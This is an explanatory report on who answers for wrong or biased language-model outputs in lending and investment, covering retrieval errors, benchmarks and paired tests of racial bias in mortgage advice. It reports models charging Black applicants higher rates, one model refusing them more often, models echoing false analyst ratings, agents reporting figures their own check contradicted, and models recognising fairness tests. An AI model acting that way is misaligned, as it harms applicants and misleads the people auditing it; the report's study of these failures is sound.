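# Who is accountable when language-model tools give wrong or biased answers in credit and investment decisions

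## How language-model tools enter financial decisions, and who could answer for them

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT is the most familiar example. Banks, lenders, investment advisers and ordinary savers now use these models to answer financial questions, such as how much debt a company carries, whether an applicant will repay, or which fund to buy. Sometimes the answer is wrong, or worse for one group of people than for another. When someone loses money or a loan as a result, the question is who must explain the outcome and who must pay for it.

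Courts and regulators have rarely had to decide who is accountable for a language model's answers in finance. Most of the relevant rulings and penalties concern older credit-scoring or trading software, or chatbots in other industries, and lawyers can dispute how far each one applies.

Much of what language-model tools do in finance is read text. *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance* (Bagattini, Brière and colleagues) summarises a June 2024 workshop that the EU's securities regulator held with two research institutes. Its examples include models that pull figures out of bank statements and tax forms, and models that turn company filings into signals to buy or sell. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers. In some of the designs it describes, the language model only converts text into a risk indicator, which a conventional statistical model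 combines with other data. An error in reading the text then produces a credit score that looks normal.

### How a retrieval-augmented tool answers a question

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, so it can't draw on a filing published last week. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If an analyst asks for a company's interest expense last year, for example, a RAG system first finds relevant passages in a document store, and a language model then answers from them.

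1. Split. Before anyone asks anything, software cuts every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. Index. A second, smaller model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool stores the lists, ideally with labels for company, document type and date.
3. Retrieve. The tool turns the question into numbers in the same way and picks the handful of passages that lie closest. A common measure of closeness treats the two lists as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. For a question q and a passage d this is (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.
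4. Generate. The tool puts the question and the passages into one prompt, with an instruction to answer from the passages, and the model writes the answer, often with a link to the source.

Splitting documents causes errors mostly in tables. If the cut falls between the header row and the figures, the passage contains numbers without their years or the "in thousands" label, and the model may well misread which number belongs to which year. Indexing errors are harder to notice. If someone forgets to load the latest filing, or loads it without removing the one it replaces, the store contains an outdated figure that was correct when the company published it.

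Searching by similarity of meaning is also a poor way to make distinctions that matter in finance. A company's 2023 and 2025 reports may describe interest expense in nearly the same words, so the two sentences get nearly the same numbers and closeness scores. The same problem arises with two subsidiaries of one group, or two people who share a name. A careful builder filters by date or identity before searching by meaning, which works as long as the labels are right.

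In the last step, the model can hallucinate, meaning it produces a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources. If the passages don't contain the figure it needs, it may generate a plausible one. It may also have the right numbers but divide them incorrectly. Researchers have measured how often such tools fail on real company filings.

Group bias, by contrast, can come from the model's training, before the tool retrieves any documents. If the training text associates a group with unpaid debts, the answer can lean against an applicant from that group even when every retrieved passage is accurate. Because one answer can't show this bias, testers have to submit the same application many times, changing only the applicant's group, as researchers have done with mortgage applications.

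### Two invented cases

Case A is a business loan. The bank lends only to companies whose interest cover, meaning operating profit divided by interest expense, is at least 2.0. The applicant has an operating profit of 60m and an interest expense of 40m, so its cover is 60 / 40 = 1.5 and it does not qualify. But the tool takes the interest expense from an old filing, where it was 20m, so cover appears to be 60 / 20 = 3.0. The bank makes the loan and the company defaults.

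There is no hallucination in case A. The 20m is a real number from a real filing, and an analyst who follows the link will find it exactly where the tool pointed. What the analyst has to notice is the date on the cover. (Strictly, the company might have defaulted at any level of cover. What the error did was get the loan past a rule that would have stopped it.)

Case B is a consumer loan. The tool searches credit records for the applicant but retrieves a record of default for another person with the same name, and the bank refuses the loan.

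In case A, the bank loses money. The borrower got the loan it asked for, and the loss falls on the bank's shareholders, or on depositors and the public if it is large enough to make the bank fail. In case B, the harm falls on someone outside the bank, who borrows elsewhere at a worse rate or goes without. The bank loses only the profit on one small loan.

The difference matters because the bank's self-interest does a fair amount to correct errors in case A but very little in case B. After a default in case A, people go back to the file to see what went wrong, so the bank has both the motive and the means to fix its tool. In case B, the bank never made the loan, so it can't find out whether the applicant would have repaid. The applicant sees neither the tool nor the passage it retrieved, and may never learn that there is an error to dispute unless the bank has a duty to give reasons.

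Whether the bank or the borrower is harmed depends on the direction of the error, not on whether the loan is to a business or a consumer. If the tool in case A had doubled a sound company's interest expense, the bank would have turned the company away, and the harm would again have fallen on someone outside the bank.

### How far firms use such tools

Surveys give some sense of how widely financial firms use these tools, though most ask about AI in general, which includes older statistical scoring. The broadest recent survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), covered 352 financial firms, 146 AI vendors and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Among the firms, 71% had adopted generative AI, which produces content such as text. For the tasks in cases A and B, 54% had at least a pilot of AI in credit risk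 and underwriting, while for investment research the share was 69% among fintechs (younger, technology-led firms) and 49% among traditional institutions. Of the 176 firms that reported AI in investment research, 115 were still testing or developing it. Participation was voluntary and the sample leans towards smaller firms, so the figures may well overstate adoption.

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, and generative AI accounted for 56% of all the systems they reported. In the 2024 edition, foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI) made up 17% of uses, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). The share clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain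 because the two categories don't match exactly.

Firms have been much slower to let the tools decide. Among the 105 British firms that completed the full survey, DIGIT reports that 80% used agents (AI that takes several steps toward a goal) to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the coming year. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own.

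The situation in the United States looks similar. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a May 2026 report from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The regulator found that banks use generative and agentic AI mostly for productivity and customer experience, with people overseeing the work. It added that banks might consider extending AI's use to "material financial decisions".

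EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* reports a June and July 2026 survey of 300 bank executives, sponsored by the technology companies SAS and Microsoft. Ten percent said AI already made autonomous credit or risk decisions at their bank, and 76% expected it to do so at scale within five years. The 10% probably doesn't contradict the British 2%, since the executives were answering about AI of any kind and lenders have automated simple credit decisions for decades.

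These low autonomy figures offer little reassurance about cases A and B, because neither case needs an autonomous tool. An employee can sign off both decisions, and the harm comes from what the employee was given to read. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks let AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. Such use would count as decision support in a survey. Group bias would mostly go unnoticed, since 65% of the firms that answered the question told the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that they do not monitor their models for bias or discrimination.

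### The parties

Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* describes an AI supply chain where separate companies may develop the core model, collect and clean the data, and package the result into a product. The people inside the bank and the customer bring the total to seven parties who might have to answer for a decision or be owed an answer about it.

- The model developer trains the general-purpose model, usually without knowing what any particular bank will ask of it. At the time of the Cambridge survey 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI.
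- The tool supplier builds the splitting, indexing and retrieval around the model. A missing date filter in case A would be its doing, unless the bank built the tool itself.
- The data supplier provides the filings or credit records. In case B a credit bureau may have merged two people's files, and then the tool correctly retrieved a bad record.
- The deploying firm is the bank, lender, adviser or fund that uses the tool in its business. It chose the tool, and it makes the loan.
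- The employee who relies on the answer could have checked it, at least in theory.
- The senior manager approved the tool, or runs the part of the business that uses it.
- The customer is often the one who gets hurt, and sometimes also the user. A saver who asks a general-purpose chatbot which fund to buy has no deploying firm in between.

A bank often knows little about what happens further up this chain. DIGIT reports that outside companies provide 53% of the AI systems that British firms class as highly material. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

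### Accountability and liability

Accountability is a duty to explain an outcome to someone who can impose consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to compensate a loss or pay a penalty. Both often fall on the same party, but they don't have to. For example, the manager behind case A may have to explain the default to the board, and may lose a bonus over it, without owing anyone compensation.

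Liability can be fault-based, strict or vicarious. Under fault-based liability, the claimant has to show that the defendant took less care than the law requires and that this caused the loss. The applicant in case B might have to prove that the bank never matched dates of birth, which is hard to do from outside the bank. Under strict liability, a maker can owe compensation for damage caused by its defective product however careful it was, though the claimant still has to prove the defect and the damage. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, typically an employer for what an employee does on the job, so the bank can be liable for its analyst's wrong. It fits the tool badly because software is not a legal person that can commit a wrong. A claimant would more naturally argue that the bank itself acted through the tool.

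When several parties contributed to a harm, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance distinguishes shared liability, where each party owes only its own share, from joint liability, where any one of them can owe the whole. Suppose the applicant in case B proves a loss of $10,000, and a court puts 70% of the blame on the bank and 30% on the tool supplier, which is bankrupt and can pay nothing. The applicant collects $7,000 under shared liability. Under joint liability, the bank pays all $10,000, and its claim against the supplier for the other $3,000 is worthless.

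The same survey asked who should be primarily accountable when AI causes harm. Among regulators, 38% named the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors. Firms (35%) and vendors (39%) most often preferred to decide case by case, an option chosen by 29% of regulators. Few respondents wanted vendors to be directly liable, including only 8% of firms. The Cambridge researchers connect the regulators' answer to a long-standing principle that a financial firm remains responsible for its services regardless of who built the technology. They also caution that regulators' limited support for shared accountability may come from doubts about how it would work in practice.

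Under the survey's definition, the allocation is made case by case, typically by contract between the parties. That can work for case A, where the bank bears the loss and negotiated the contract. The applicant in case B has no contract with the tool supplier and no say in the one the bank signed. Consumers seem to sense this gap. When Consumer Reports surveyed 4,073 American adults in autumn 2025, 75% had some degree of worry that financial firms' use of AI might produce biased or unfair results, and 8% thought current law protects them adequately.

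## Tests of tools that answer investment questions from company documents

A bank that bears the loss from a wrong answer, as in case A, has good reason to test how often its tool is wrong before relying on it. The usual method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that experts have already answered. Benchmark results also matter for accountability, because a party that could easily have found an error by testing has a weak excuse for missing it.

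### FinanceBench

*FINANCEBENCH* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) contains 10,231 questions on 40 listed American companies and 361 of their public filings. Some can be answered with one figure, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. Others need a calculation or a judgement, such as whether a company's operating margins are consistent from year to year. The researchers tested several models on 150 questions and checked every answer by hand.

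The tests also varied how the model got information from the filings. With a shared store, the tool searched passages from all the filings at once, as a bank's tool would have to. With a single store, it searched only the filing that contained the answer. The other two set-ups involved no search, and the model received either the whole filing (cut short if it was very long) or just the pages with the evidence.

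| What the model received | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from a shared store | GPT-4-Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| Passages from a shared store | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| Passages from a single store | GPT-4-Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| Passages from a single store | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 |
| The whole filing | GPT-4-Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| The right pages | GPT-4-Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 |

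With the shared store, GPT-4-Turbo failed to answer 121 of 150 questions correctly, or 81%. Most of those failures were refusals, which would take up some of an analyst's time but would not put a false number into a loan memo. Llama 2 answered as many questions correctly but gave five times as many wrong answers, so the two tools would score the same on a test that reports only accuracy. Some of the wrong answers included extensive calculations, and Islam and colleagues worried that these answers are "harder to catch".

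The table also helps to separate search errors from the model's own errors. Replacing the shared store with a single one changes only the search, and it raised GPT-4-Turbo's correct answers from 29 to 75. The model still made 22 errors when it was given the right pages, and these must come from its reading or its arithmetic.

A supplier can run the same comparison on its own tool. The main expense is expert time. FinanceBench took several weeks and 20 recruits with a background in finance, five of whom left because of the quality of their work. But the supplier pays only once and can spread the cost over all its customers. An analyst can catch a single wrong figure in a few minutes by opening the cited page, if the tool found the right filing.

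### Scores in 2026

The 81% failure rate is long out of date. *AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft tool that lets the model search repeatedly, open a filing and browse it. On the same 150 questions, the small model GPT-5-mini got 92% right with this tool, close to the 94% it got right when given the correct pages. A conventional tool that searches once got 24% right. The repeated searching used about 115,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search.

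*Bad Genius* (2026) also tested a model on these questions and reported a lower score, with GPT-5.4 answering 73.2% correctly. GPT-5.4 had to search 366 filings, while the Microsoft tool searched 84. The two tests also used different search tools and may have graded answers more or less strictly, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from the larger number of filings. Either way, a bank that reads "92% on FinanceBench" in a sales brochure can't assume the same result on its own documents.

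The tools a model is given can affect its accuracy more than the choice of model does. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test with 500 questions, one Claude model's accuracy differed by 71 percentage points depending on which tools it had. A supplier can't test every customer's set-up, so the deploying firm has to validate the combination of model, search and documents that its analysts will use.

FinanceBench's 150 test questions have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. For *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), experts from banks and hedge funds wrote 537 new questions, mostly about documents from 2024 or later, and other experts checked each one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 had the best score at first, 48.3%. By June 2026 the top score on a revised version was 64.4%, according to *Finance Agent* (2026), the results page of Vals AI, which runs the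 test.

Vals AI then made a harder second version of the test. On October 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led it with 65.4%. That score includes partial credit, but an answer that misses an essential fact gets none. Only 55.8% of the model's answers passed every check. Results also varied widely by task. The top score was 84.8% on earnings analysis but 34.5% on financial modelling.

Running this test is cheap for a bank. Each model answers the 450 questions in the private test set three times. At $4.38 per question, a full run with Gemini 4 Argon costs about $5,900.

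Lenders may care more about Vals AI's *CorpFin* (2026), which tests how well models understand long credit agreements. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in August 2026, at 73.2%. Vals AI has since retired the test because performance had levelled off, although the best model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

Tools also make mistakes with scanned documents. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had to find one figure in scanned US Treasury records. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0%. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by a single digit, and the agents tended to report the number they had read even when their own check contradicted it. The supplier could fix much of this with little effort by making the tool show the mismatch it has already found, whereas an analyst would have to compare the answer with the scan digit by digit.

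Some suppliers do test before they switch models. Hebbia, which sells a document-analysis tool to financial firms, runs each new Claude model against the one it would replace, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. (This is a customer story on the model developer's own website, so neither company is a neutral witness.)

### Summaries that change the decision

A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tested how often this happens with disclosures from the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. They used 300 extracts of management's discussion of results from quarterly reports and 297 transcripts of calls with investors. GPT-5.4-mini summarized each text in 4% to 5% of its original length.

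Two other models then read either the original or the summary and assigned probabilities to three views of the stock: bearish, neutral and bullish. The researchers averaged three readings of each text. If the most probable view differed between the original and the summary, they counted a flip. They also measured smaller shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the three probabilities:

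d = ½ Σ |p_summary(v) − p_original(v)|

Suppose the original gives 10% bearish, 20% neutral and 70% bullish, and the summary gives 30%, 20% and 50%. Then d = ½ (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. There is no flip, but the case for buying is noticeably weaker.

Summaries flipped the decision for 31.5% of the report extracts and 24.9% of the calls. Some of these flips would have happened without summaries, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. When the models reread the originals, the decision flipped for 7.0% of the extracts and 5.7% of the calls. For the report extracts, the average distance was 0.153 with summaries and 0.050 with rereading.

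Missing caveats explain part of the effect. Facts that qualify a headline figure, such as a comparison or an offsetting cost, made up 25% of the report extracts but only 9% of the summaries. For example, a summary might keep a jump in revenue and drop the sentence that attributes it to a one-off sale. When the researchers added the missing caveats back to summaries that had flipped a decision, 37% of those decisions returned to the original view. Adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts restored only 16% to 19%.

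The decision-makers in this experiment were models, and human analysts may react differently. A flip is a departure from what the full text suggested, but it isn't necessarily a worse investment. There is some evidence that the departure matters, though, because Lee and colleagues found that a commercial product's forecasts of stock returns were worse when they were based on plain summaries instead of the original documents.

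An analyst can't easily catch this failure. Links to the source let a reader check what is in the summary, but finding what is missing means reading the whole document. The supplier or the firm can run the researchers' comparison on a sample of documents for little more than the price of the extra model calls.

Telling the model to keep caveats and comparisons reduced flips in the report extracts from 31.5% to 21.2%. It raised the cost of all 300 summaries from $6.69 to $8.06, an increase of about half a cent per summary. A more elaborate method, in which an agent checks two models' summaries against the source and picks the better supported one, lowered the rate to 19.5%, but the improvement over the simpler method was not statistically significant.

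### Following a rating in the source

Investment tools also read other people's opinions. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each opening with a bullish, neutral or bearish rating. They gave 19 models three versions of every report: the original, one without the opening sentence, and one with that sentence replaced by a false rating. They told the models to analyse each version and provide their own rating.

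With the true rating in view, GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 94.6% of the time, compared with 87.4% when the rating was absent. With a false rating, it agreed with the falsehood 33.5% of the time. GPT-4 did so 48.8% of the time, and the full range ran from 11% to 60%. (The scores in the paper's table average 38%, although its text gives about 30%.)

Some of these matches could be coincidental, because a model might have disagreed with the analyst anyway. Without any rating, GPT-5 departed from the analyst's view in 12.6% of cases, so coincidence could account for a match rate of at most 12.6%. Its actual rate was 33.5%, so the false rating had a real effect. Google's small gemma-7b, which had the lowest score, matched the false rating 11.5% of the time and disagreed with analysts 12.4% of the time without any rating, so there is no sign that the false rating influenced it. All of these models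 are older than the best models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

A false rating could reach a real tool through a labelling mistake or deliberate tampering. The more common danger is that analysts' actual ratings are skewed towards optimism. Analysts rated 72% of the companies bullish and only 26 companies bearish, so a tool that follows their ratings will also lean bullish.

Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with how the stocks later performed. The analysts were right 33% of the time, and most models that saw their ratings did about as well. Some models did slightly better without the rating. But 40% of the stocks fell into the neutral category, so someone who answered "neutral" every time would have beaten the analysts and all the models. The experiment is good evidence that models follow opinions in their sources, but not that any of them can pick stocks.

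Opening the source doesn't help an analyst detect this problem, and finding the same rating at the top of the report may even reassure them. The firm can detect it by running a sample of reports through the tool twice, with and without the rating. This doubles the cost of the model calls for that sample, but the cost is small. A supplier could build the same comparison into the product.

### Why a test score can flatter the tool

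A firm that relies on published scores also has to ask whether the tests were sound. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) checked 164 papers on language models in finance for discussion of five flaws, and found that no single flaw was discussed in more than 28% of them.

A test has look-ahead bias if it lets the model use information from after the date of the supposed decision. If a model trained in 2025 "predicts" stock prices for 2018, it may be repeating prices from its training data. Testers often rely on the model's stated training cutoff, but models sometimes have information about later events. Giving the model only documents with early dates is not enough either, because publishers edit web pages and leave the original date in place. Search engines add to the problem because their rankings reflect what later turned out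 to be important.

*Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, a paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, takes the stricter view that any test on historical data has this flaw. It proposes testing models on earnings announcements as they come out. A firm can test its own tool this way, and the main drawback is the wait for enough new announcements.

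Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the stock market. Suppose a tool answers 80% of questions correctly for companies that survive and 50% for those that fail, and one company in ten fails. Its true accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%, but a test on survivors shows 80%. Even this three-point difference matters, because a lender loses money mainly on companies that fail, and the tool gets half the questions about those companies wrong. Only two of the 164 papers mentioned this bias. A lender can correct for it better than most suppliers can, because it has files on its past borrowers, including those that defaulted.

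The other three flaws are narrative bias, objective bias and cost bias. Narrative bias occurs when a tidy explanation goes beyond the evidence. Objective bias occurs when training rewards confident answers over admissions of doubt, and cost bias when a test ignores trading costs, delays and the price of running the model. Objective bias makes the difference between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 on FinanceBench more important, because a supplier that tunes its tool only for accuracy has no reason to prefer that it refuse to answer rather than guess.

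Tuning can also mislead the supplier. In *Bad Genius*, one automated method of adjusting a FinanceBench tool raised its score on 30 practice questions from 81.1% to 84.4%. On 45 new questions, the adjusted tool scored 67.1%, while the original scored 76.9%. A supplier relying on the practice score would have shipped the worse tool. To guard against this, a firm has to pay its own experts to write test questions that the supplier has never seen.

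### How many errors get past reviewers

Whatever errors testing leaves behind reach the people who review the answers. Suppose a tool gives 400 answers a week, 3% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the wrong ones. The number that get through is

400 × 0.03 × (1 − 0.70) = 12 × 0.30 = 3.6 a week,

or about 187 a year. Each now carries a reviewer's approval. An error rate of 3% is also generous by the standards of the benchmarks above. At 8%, the rate that goes with the 92% score on FinanceBench, 9.6 errors a week would get through.

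The reviewer's 70% catch rate is unlikely to last. At an error rate of 3%, a reviewer sees about 32 correct answers for every wrong one, and may well start to skim after a few weeks. If the catch rate falls to 40%, the reviewer misses 7.2 errors a week, twice as many as before, even though the tool's error rate is still 3%.

Managers face a similar temptation. If each check takes five minutes, 400 checks take about 33 hours a week and catch 8.4 errors, or one error for every four hours of work. With an error rate of 1% and the same care, each error caught costs about twelve hours, and review starts to look like an obvious place to save money. (A better tool still helps. At 1%, the catch rate would have to fall to 10% before as many errors got through as in the first example.)

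The calculation treats errors as independent, but often they aren't. One outdated filing in the document store can cause errors in every answer about that company until somebody replaces it. The firm also can't observe its catch rate directly, since nobody records the errors that everyone missed. It can estimate the rate by adding answers with known errors to the reviewers' queue, which takes some staff time. Researchers have run experiments on how well people catch such errors.

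## An experiment on race in mortgage recommendations

Checking answers one at a time doesn't reveal group bias. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) therefore sent language models the same mortgage applications repeatedly, changing the applicant's race.

### What the researchers did and found

The researchers started with 1,000 real applications that American lenders reported to the government for 2022. Each prompt gave the loan amount, property value, income, debt-to-income ratio, and state. The public data leave out credit scores, so the researchers supplied three (640, 715 and 790) and combined each with two races, Black and white. That made six versions of every application, or 6,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model had to output a decision on whether to approve the loan and an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

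The main tests used GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's best models in April 2024. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for them. The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points and the interest gap was 0.47 points. On an average loan of $334,000, that interest gap adds about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

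For a sense of scale, the researchers converted the approval gap into credit-score points. A score 61 points higher (one standard deviation) raised GPT-4 Turbo's approval rate by 4.3 points, so the gap was equivalent to

(8.5 / 4.3) × 61 ≈ 120 points.

This number is so large partly because credit scores had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's approvals, which makes the divisor small. The 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had a far larger approval gap, 32 points, but the same formula gives only about 67 credit-score points because its approvals depended heavily on the score. The average across models was about 52.

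| Model | Approved, white | Approved, Black | Extra interest for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 87% | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96% | 87% | 0.35 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 0.19 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8b | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 70b | 99% | 99% | 0.24 |

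All eight models recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, including the one that approved every applicant. A lender that checked only approvals would have judged three of the models unbiased.

Claude 3 Opus also declined to answer much more often when the applicant was Black. It gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, even after up to ten attempts. If a bank's tool did this, it could delay those applications, and approval rates wouldn't show the delay.

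### Why a paired test works

In ordinary lending records, race is correlated with other factors that affect lending decisions. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* found that minority applicants in the United States tend to have lower credit scores and more debt, and that such risk factors explain most of the gap in denials at real lenders. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data explained at least some of it. An analyst using such records can never be sure that unrecorded differences don't explain the rest. In a paired test, the white and Black versions of an application differ only in the race label, so if the white version does systematically better, the label caused it.

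Suppose a lender runs 1,000 applications through its tool twice, once with each label, and gets these (invented) results:

| | Approved as Black | Refused as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as white | 850 | 45 |
| Refused as white | 15 | 90 |

The approval rates are 89.5% and 86.5%. The whole gap of 3 points comes from the 60 pairs in which the answer changed: (45 − 15) / 1,000 = 3%. If race made no difference, those 60 pairs should split roughly evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

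(45 − 15)² / (45 + 15) = 900 / 60 = 15.

The result would exceed 3.84 by chance only about one time in twenty, so a result of 15 is strong evidence of bias. If the lender had instead compared two separate groups of 1,000 people with the same approval rates, the result would have been about 4.3, only slightly above 3.84.

Randomness in the model's answers will also flip some pairs, but about equally in both directions. Comparing more than two groups is harder. In *AgentFairBench*, a public set of paired tests that includes lending, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out that chance alone makes the spread between the highest and lowest of six groups larger than the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Without any bias, the spread would be about 2.25 times that difference, so a tester who uses the difference as a baseline could mistake chance for bias.

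### What it can't show about a lender

A paired test measures how one model responds to one prompt. It can't show whom the lender's advertising reaches, who gives up before applying, or whether loan officers follow the tool's recommendation. It also gives Black and white applicants the same credit scores by design, so it leaves out any disadvantage caused by differences in those scores. A lender whose tool passes the test could still refuse Black applicants far more often than white ones. If underwriters ignore the tool, the lender's decisions could also be fair even when the tool fails.

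Bowen and colleagues chose mortgages as a test bed. They don't expect lenders to use an off-the-shelf model for underwriting, but their result matters for any tool that reads customer files.

The researchers checked whether the model might have been picking up a real difference in risk. For another 1,000 loans, all approved, they had the borrowers' true credit scores and later payment records. Black and white borrowers were about equally likely to fall behind on payments, and real lenders charged similar interest rates to Black and white borrowers with similar credit risk. GPT-4 Turbo also recommended similar rates for both groups when the prompt left out race. When the prompt included race, the model recommended rates 0.43 percentage points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers with the same risk profile.

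### Proxies

Lenders normally leave race out, but other details in a file, known as proxies, can carry the same information. The applicant's name is nearly always included, and a tool that retrieves bank statements or letters may add many more proxies.

When Bowen and colleagues replaced the race label with names that most Americans associate with one racial group, GPT-4 Turbo approved applicants with Black names 1.3 percentage points less often and recommended interest rates 0.10 percentage points higher. These gaps were 15% and 29% as large as those found when race was stated. When they used cities instead of names, recommended rates were 0.06 percentage points higher in each state's most heavily Black city than in its least heavily Black city, with no clear gap in approvals. A postcode could well be a stronger signal of race than a city, since it covers a smaller and often more uniform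 area.

Schools can work the same way. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave five models simulated mortgage applicants who had attended either Howard University, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young University, where under 1% of students are Black. With a full set of financial details in the prompt, the average rate was higher for the Howard graduate in all five models, by 0.01 to 0.16 points. (The two universities differ in religion as well as race, so race may not account for all of this.)

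Writing style carries some information about a person's background. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) told models to rewrite consumer complaints about financial firms in 36 styles while keeping every fact. Three systems, two of which had also done rewriting, then chose a remedy for each complaint. Complaints in styles typical of older, college-educated or wealthier people did slightly better, but no gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, so for any one person, incidental wording mattered more than group membership.

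Tests based on names need to use many names. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study, an apparent gap in one model came from a single white man's name, Greg Baker, which the model rated lower than every other name. A test that used only that name to represent white men could have shown a bias that didn't exist.

### Newer models

In a later experiment, Cook and Kazinnik also stated race directly, using five models from 2024. When given full financial details, all five recommended higher rates for Black applicants, by 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points. When the prompt contained only a credit score and race, one of the models, Command R, instead recommended rates 0.97 percentage points lower for Black applicants.

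Two studies from 2026 found no racial gap in approvals. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, Bank of England staff writing in a personal capacity, gave Google's small Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name. The answer changed in 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, which is what chance would produce. With a gap of 1.3 points, like the one for names in GPT-4 Turbo, the white name would have been favoured in about 20 more pairs than the Black name, rather than two more. Two other small models also showed no gap.

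Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a demographic gap after they corrected for multiple comparisons. They could not rule out a small penalty when a model ranks loan applicants side by side. The advantage a candidate gained from being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

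These results are encouraging, but both studies used only names, so the right comparison is with the 1.3-point gap for names, not the 8.5-point gap with race stated. Neither study asked for an interest rate, where Bowen and colleagues found a gap in every model. In *MortarBench*, a test of agents that process mortgage applications, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) still found bias connected with non-English names.

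Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually recognise an obvious test. When given identical applications side by side under different names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked the purpose of the request, they identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. A lender testing for bias would do better to submit each version in a separate session, presented as an ordinary application.

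### Whether one sentence solves the problem

Bowen and colleagues also tried adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. In GPT-4 Turbo, the approval gap disappeared and the interest gap shrank from 0.35 to 0.14 points. A lender can add the sentence with almost no effort and without access to the model's internals.

There are two reasons not to treat the problem as solved, though. The researchers tested the sentence on only one model, with race stated in the prompt, so their results don't show whether it works when a name or city suggests race. The sentence also lowered the average rate for white applicants by 0.11 points, so a lender that added it would change its prices for everyone.

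The wording also matters a lot. A more legalistic instruction to comply with fair-lending law removed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap, but approvals for white applicants fell by 4.2 points and their rates rose by 0.18 points. Rates for Black applicants also rose, by just under 0.08 points. A lender that tracked only the interest gap would have counted this as progress, even though rates rose for both groups.

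Cook and Kazinnik object that an instruction like this may mask the bias without removing it. They instead adjusted the model's internal calculations as it ran, which cut the gap in interest rates by a third on average and by up to 70%. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, so a bank that rents GPT or Claude over the internet can't use it. Masking may be good enough for such a bank as long as the gap stays closed on its own applications, which it can only know by continuing to measure the gap.

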